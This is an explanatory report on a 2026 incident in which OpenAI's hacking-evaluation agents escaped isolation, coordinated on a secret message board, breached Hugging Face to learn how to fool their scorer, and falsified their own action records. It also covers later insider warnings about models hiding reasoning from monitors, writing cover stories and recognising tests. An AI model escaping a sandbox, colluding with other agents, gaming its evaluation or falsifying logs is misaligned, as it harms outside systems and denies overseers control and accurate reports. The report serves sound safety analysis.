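In July 2026 OpenAI's staff, and later a group of outsiders, had to explain a fault that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure that ability in full. It ran the models as agents that were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. Some of the agents escaped this isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. No person had told them to do this. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

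### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, the evaluator that had examined four companies' internal models earlier in the year, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had neither provided nor approved. The agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

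Those 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent soon joined in, and a few refused. The written reasoning of those that joined showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

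The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included a check on how the data was obtained, so the agents could have passed by handing in what they already had.

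### What staff had already seen

OpenAI's staff had come across parts of this behaviour three times before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
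| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the on-call staff knew by then that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages, and they let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash were unaware of the agents' message board or did not see why it mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one the day after the tests resumed. As at Boeing, different people knew about different parts of the danger, though here they had only six weeks to combine what they knew.

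After the attack, OpenAI used AI models to search millions of records of its models at work, and found more evidence in the records from training. During one of the training runs that produced the experimental model, agents increasingly tried to probe the surrounding computer systems and engaged more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorised contact with each other. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it led to high scores. In May, agents in training had also used Hugging Face without authorisation, though OpenAI found no connection with the July attack.

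OpenAI says it tuned this search with hindsight. But the company had known for a decade about models cheating for rewards. It also knew that some of the ExploitGym tasks might be impossible, because the designers had said so publicly. An outsider could have learned about the possibly impossible tasks from the paper, but only OpenAI's staff could have found out how its agents behaved when given one.

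### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the attack. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company uses other AI models to check that reasoning for signs of cheating or more serious misbehavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. They did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack.

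The agents' reasoning contained plenty of warning signs. "This is arguably unauthorized," one agent wrote while considering the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. By then OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

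An alert also helps only if people act on it. On 27 June, a security tool raised the alarm and staff traced the cause, but the run continued. OpenAI now expects people who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule requires proof from anyone who wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt, the night before the Challenger launch, that they had to prove the shuttle was not ready.

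### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

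On 19 July an alert at OpenAI pointed to strange activity in the company's own research systems. The agents had turned to OpenAI's computers. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but investigating it led staff to the attack. On 20 July they found material from Hugging Face among files that agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised some of it, and its own investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the public the following day.

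Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face could see the damage but did not know the cause. OpenAI had a full record of the cause but had not looked at it. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their findings.

### Whether anyone had warned

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. But no OpenAI employee is known to have given a warning like Robbie Miller's email at Uber. OpenAI describes what its staff saw and which alerts they received, but it does not mention an employee who predicted that agents would attack another company. It also does not say what the team that saw the message board in May thought of it, or whether anyone on that team wanted to stop the tests.

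The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. These opening allegations rest on what the agents did and what the company decided, and they do not include a warning from an employee.

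OpenAI's admissions support part of the state's case. By 7 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet, communicate in secret and take over an internal service, so another escape was foreseeable when the tests resumed. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would work together, or that they would break into another company to learn about a scoring check that did not exist.

The lawsuit covers more than one attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI's officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. California wants a court order against the practices it calls unfair and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort"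 to understand the problem, that every major AI laboratory had faced the same problem, and that it was working constructively with the state.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions at some length. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

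OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The investigators could publish the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. For example, OpenAI let them publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than a hundred. The investigators state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

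METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and in Wijk and colleagues' report the investigators acknowledge worrying that their findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

Many of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They never caught the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

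### What the outsiders had wrong

Cotra later listed five things that she had badly misjudged when the investigation began:

1. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that one agent had started, and not 1,200 that had found one another.
2. She had thought that the agents' messages might be little more than notes they came across by accident. The investigators found several places where agents were holding conversations.
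3. She had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.
4. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the rest.
5. She had not expected them to work so hard at falsifying the records of what they had done.

Cotra studies AI risk for a living and had read what OpenAI had published by then. If she could be this wrong, other outsiders had little chance of understanding the attack from public information. OpenAI did not fully understand it either. Its investigation was still under way, and both OpenAI and the visitors kept revising their understanding of what had happened.

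The extra visits were important because OpenAI had planned for only two days, and the investigators discovered the efforts to falsify records on the fifth of the six days. Until the third visit, they also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had given the others hundreds of assignments.

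On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They could not tell from this sample how many agents had read the board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

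The investigators needed insiders at almost every step. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on its researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data. But OpenAI's own account of the motive shows that having the records was not enough. Its technical report describes the attack mostly as an attempt to steal solutions, and only its shorter summary gives more weight to the agents' ideas about the scorer. The outside investigators, who had not seen either document, made those ideas central to their explanation. They had not built the models or run the tests, which is further evidence that access can matter more than having built the system.

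Cotra also concluded that within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that such an operation could eventually lead to an AI takeover. This warning is a forecast, and the transcripts support it by showing how far agents will go when they work together.

### What the terms left out

The agreement kept the investigators from examining who at OpenAI had known what. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they examined came from that week. The sightings in May fell outside that week, as did the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or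 its plans for preventing another attack.

They had earlier published what they thought such an inquiry should cover, and three of their topics are missing: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI added the question of whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

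The narrow terms are defensible, because three people could not have investigated everything in six days. OpenAI also brought them in while it was still working out what had happened, rather than waiting until it had a finished story, and invited them back twice when they said that the data were incomplete. In its reply to California's lawsuit, OpenAI cited the independent report as evidence of its openness. The report is fair evidence of that, but it cannot show whether OpenAI ignored the earlier signs, because the investigators had agreed not to look into that question.

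### Three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. An employee who discusses a safety problem with an outside researcher may reveal something confidential, and may consider the conversation part of the job while the company considers it a serious breach. One account could also be wrong. A company can use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to get rid of critics, and people who have broken an important rule can believe that the company had another motive. The explanation may not be the same for all three.

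To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information each person shared, with whom, and with whose approval. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who handled similar information the same way but had not raised concerns. Without these details, the dispute may remain unresolved, as many complaints of retaliation at American nuclear plants do.

The dispute does not show whether any of the three had foreseen the July attack, but it may affect how much outsiders learn about the next one. The METR and Redwood inquiry depended on employees who talked freely with the company's permission, and staff who are unsure what they are permitted to say may say less, whichever account is true. In August, before the dismissals, a group of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct, according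 to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What neither side could establish

OpenAI's staff missed the attack even though the evidence was on their own computers, and the outsiders could reconstruct it only after OpenAI gave them that evidence. There were some questions that neither group could answer.

The records may not be fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own monitors read. The two accounts could both be true if the monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, but the inquiry's terms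 did not cover checking the company's claims.

The investigators also did not learn why the attack weakened. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important organisers, stopped at the same time. They had not discussed running out of time, and the investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down. Nobody knows what the agents would have done if they had kept going. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came a week later.

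## The warnings from AI company staff in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both companies were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Coxon's first post had 169 million views five days later. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, also over safety, drew about 6 million views.

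No OpenAI employee is known to have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but after it many AI staff predicted something far worse. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed by September, according to the CNN report *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). Unlike the signers of the 2024 letter, who had wanted permission to warn, these signers wanted a policy. We can tell from their number that worry is widespread inside the companies, but not how many of them reached it independently.

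Coxon's posts are a better test of what an insider knows, because his job put him in a better position to judge some of his claims than others. He wrote about his colleagues' beliefs, the companies' conduct and the future of AI.

### What his colleagues believe

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He was well placed to know this because he had worked with them and heard them talk.

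Colleagues soon confirmed it under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who had led Anthropic's experiment with the hidden goal, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior staff are generally the most worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

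It is less clear how many people share the fear. Coxon thought many OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) believes a substantial group at the leading companies holds similar views, but he is not sure it is a majority. Employees who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to reply to him in public. An anonymous survey of all staff could answer the question.

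Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people worry more as they see more. But senior staff may have been the most concerned from the start. Many senior researchers were among the first to expect rapid progress in AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety.

### How the companies behave

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the charge that neither company acts responsibly should not be read as an accusation of broken rules. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies should not be deciding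 alone whether to build such systems. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and who should accept it, and a pretraining researcher has no special authority on either question.

He was more specific on 5 October, when he testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). He also said he had spent his last months at Anthropic trying to automate himself. Outsiders lack this kind of hands-on knowledge. Someone with inside access could easily check the claim about code review, for example by comparing how long reviewers spent on each code change this year and last.

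Coxon could have seen only part of this himself, though. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for just four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer put it at six weeks and was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion" in that time. Even if he had been there for four months, Coxon knew OpenAI's habits much better than Anthropic's.

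Another witness at the hearing, Alex Turner, gave the most detailed account of a company's conduct. He had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract that he said placed no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner took part in these events, and dated emails could confirm or refute his account.

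David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the inevitable failures of this method were becoming more serious as the technology grew stronger, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. Robinson had watched this trial and error from inside the company, but the failure he cited, of AI going rogue during testing, was already public, so a reader could follow his argument without trusting him.

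Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and that it built its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The reply does not address his point about unchecked code. At the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk of losing control was.

### What future AI will do

Coxon's most alarming claims were forecasts. He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that humans could lose control of events by the end of 2027. In New York he said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control, and that this could end in extinction.

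Coxon's job gave him evidence for the first part of this argument. A pretraining researcher sees how much each new model improves before the public does, so when he wrote that progress was not slowing, he knew something that outsiders could only guess. His job helped him much less with the step from powerful AI to human extinction. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he came across that argument at school, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which anyone can read. Working at the companies may later have convinced him that the danger was close.

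Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", which means by about September 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, and some accounts of the exchange conflated the two dates. CNN also reported Hubinger's figure as *under* 10 per cent. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to produce one. He considered current models relatively low in risk, but worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might arrive sooner than expected.

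Hubinger knew first-hand that Anthropic had no plan, because making one is close to his job. But his 10 per cent figure is a personal estimate, and someone with the same job might put it at 1 per cent or 50. He could not derive it from a count of past cases, as Louis Ullian had derived his failure rate for rockets, because there are none.

Waiting ten years will barely test the estimate either. Suppose that someone in 2026 thinks the true risk over ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or close to zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, because survival was likely even at that figure. Anyone who wants to judge Hubinger as a forecaster will have to look at his shorter-term predictions.

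### Models that outsiders have not seen

Insiders have their clearest advantage with models that the public cannot use. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

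These models are undoubtedly powerful. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The claims about control are harder to assess. Mills's sources described types of misbehaviour that could be tested, but the report does not name the models that misbehaved, describe the tests or say how often the models failed them. Two dozen people may also have been describing the same few incidents. Some were making predictions, like the researcher who said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

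Both companies accepted part of the criticism. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the strongest models are hard to control. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's account of leaders who are frightened in private.

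Outsiders have been able to check and confirm at least one claim about how models behave. Coxon told Axios that models realise when someone is testing them, and that this was now "just a daily fact" of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In December it reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

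### The doubters

Lambert defended Coxon's sincerity but not his forecast. He wrote that many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are "out of touch" and work with a "religious energy" that distorts how they see technical progress. He thought AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure were worth debating, but that complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth debating.

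Lambert's main disagreement with the staff is about recursive self-improvement. The staff argue that AI is already superhuman in some fields and already speeds up research, so it will take over more of the work and eventually surpass people at all of it. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", because he thinks people will still have to decide who gets scarce computing power, and a model that excels at mathematics and programming may remain weak at intuition and creative thought. AI research assistants would then bring real gains, but much smaller ones than the companies expect. The Riemann proof is consistent with his view, because he already counted research mathematics among the things AI does better than people. Evidence that AI can choose a fruitful line of research without human help would count against it.

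Others were harsher. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and attributed it to the atmosphere inside the companies. That atmosphere might explain why people there believe the claim, but it would not show that they are wrong.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, argued that the danger lies in one narrow kind of agent, which has hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on its actions, and days to work unsupervised. He noted that OpenAI had searched tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He wrote that companies could stop developing the dangerous kind and lose almost no revenue. His description closely matches the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the companies want agents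 to do research for days at a time, so the category may not stay narrow.

Security specialists saw a familiar problem. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He said that if the immediate problem is agents reaching systems they should not touch, better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassured because she thought 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way through.

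Anthropic had the full records and still changed its mind about which kind of problem this is. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it put this down mostly to faulty operations. In September, after finding a fourth case, it emphasised the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

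Dinaburg and Hubinger were discussing different subjects, and they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Dinaburg was talking about the incidents so far, and Hubinger also thinks that today's models pose little risk of catastrophe. More secure test environments would be useful whichever of them is right about the next ten years.

### Who gains from the fear

Many sceptics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. They reasoned that AI powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot of money, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Strict regulation might also keep out smaller competitors. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the episode a "psy op" in reply to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that campaigners against AI risk promoted Coxon's posts within minutes. Ough's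 *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026) reports that Thayer traced some of the campaigners' funding to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic.

The *Wall Street Journal* had also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity. Lambert considered this normal for someone leaving with a message, and it doesn't affect whether the message is true.

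Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". He had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a public accusation of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their price. Hubinger and Marks had not given up their jobs, so the same defence does not apply to them. Even so, it is hard to see how the company's marketing would benefit from a senior employee saying it has no plan to stop its product from killing everyone.

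The charge of self-interest is stronger against the companies' leaders. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the largest developers and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. His suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small one. But a rule that might benefit Amodei could also be needed, and the employees who want training to stop altogether are asking for something that would cost their employers far more than his plan would.

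An employee who gives up money to warn people is probably sincere. Blake Lemoine lost his job over LaMDA and was sincere too.

### How well insiders have forecast AI

Even Lambert, who thinks lab staff are out of touch, concedes that they have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and that they forecast it better than he could have. If he is right, their forecasts deserve more weight than an outsider's, at least over the next few years.

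In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its employees and American adults, and it published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who replied, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap seems to come more from how people extend the trend than from secret knowledge of current systems. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the Riemann proof, which came within three months of the survey, already makes the staff's answer look the better one.

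The Forecasting Research Institute has scored older predictions from a tournament it ran in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In 2025 it looked at the questions that had come due. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had on average given a 24.6 per cent chance to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, though the experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

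People who knew the field were therefore less wrong about AI than skilled generalists, though both groups underestimated how fast it would progress. But the institute compared experts with superforecasters, not company staff with everyone else. It also found no clear link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was.

The estimates of catastrophe are hard to compare, because people are estimating different events over different periods:

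| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI | No date | More than 50% |
| Turner | AI takeover | No date | About 33% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

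Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period. The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed, and some of its participants would presumably give higher figures now.

Among former lab staff, Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known forecasting record. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted models that reason step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. But he published it in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so inside access cannot explain its success. In April 2025, a year after leaving, he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Early in 2026 they graded its first predictions and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had expected. Their predictions were still closer than those of people who expected very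 little to change. In November 2026 they brought their forecasts forward again, and all of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

Other insiders have correctly predicted the direction of change but got the date wrong. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That was much too early for the software industry as a whole, but eighteen months later Coxon told New York's council that AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Nobody has collected all of lab staff's predictions, so people remember the striking successes and the embarrassing failures.

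### Feeling faster

Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their November update mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Staff are in the best position to notice such a speedup, but judging it accurately is harder than it seems.

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had known for years. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

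The programmers knew their own projects well and were judging work they had just done. Outsiders did even worse. Economists whom METR asked for predictions expected savings of 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers expected 38 per cent. Experience made the programmers slightly more cautious than the outsiders, but they still could not tell whether AI was helping.

The trial is now a poor guide to how useful AI is. METR repeated it with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now seemed to finish 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent sooner. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. They were also probably too low, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR decided to change the experiment's design. AI has improved greatly since then, and the speed-up that staff report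 in late 2026 may well be real, but the first trial is a reason to time their work instead of relying on their own estimates.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 was based on a much narrower claim than Coxon's. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

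This warning identified faults in an existing model. OpenAI had tested an earlier model in the same way, so its staff could compare the two instead of deciding in the abstract how much deception was too much. Another team could have repeated the tests if OpenAI had given it access to the model. The result also changed what the company did, which delayed sales. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

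Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Kokotajlo told the New York council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment evaluations. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, and warned that a company could mistake "duct tape" for a solution. Recognising a test would not explain why a model deceived people during it, so OpenAI's decision is easier to defend than many decisions to release.

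Only parts of Coxon's forecast can be tested in this way. Someone who expects AI to escape human control by the end of 2027 should also expect earlier signs, such as models that do most research without help or regularly defeat their monitors. If staff published such predictions with dates and probabilities, others could score them long before it was clear whether the full forecast had come true.

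### Whom California's law protects

An employee with a failed test result needs someone to report it to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who make such reports. It covers only those who work for developers of the most powerful models and are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model, if this results in injury or death.

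These employees may report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate it. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may not punish employees for reporting or use contracts to prevent them from doing so. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

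Hubinger's work would probably qualify him for protection under SB 53. Coxon's probably would not have, because he trained models and did not assess their risks, even though a pretraining researcher might be the first to notice something wrong. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but careless checking of code may be legal. SB 53 does not protect anyone for posting on X or talking to a newspaper. It also does not list outside researchers among the people an employee may tell, which could matter to the three people OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

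Like the whistleblower bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the law works much better for a specific warning than for a forecast. If a company had released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra and concealed its test results, a safety tester who believed the model could cause a catastrophe could have taken the results to the attorney general. The attorney general's staff could then have compared them with what the company had published. An employee who reported only that AI might kill everyone within ten years would have given those officials very little to investigate.
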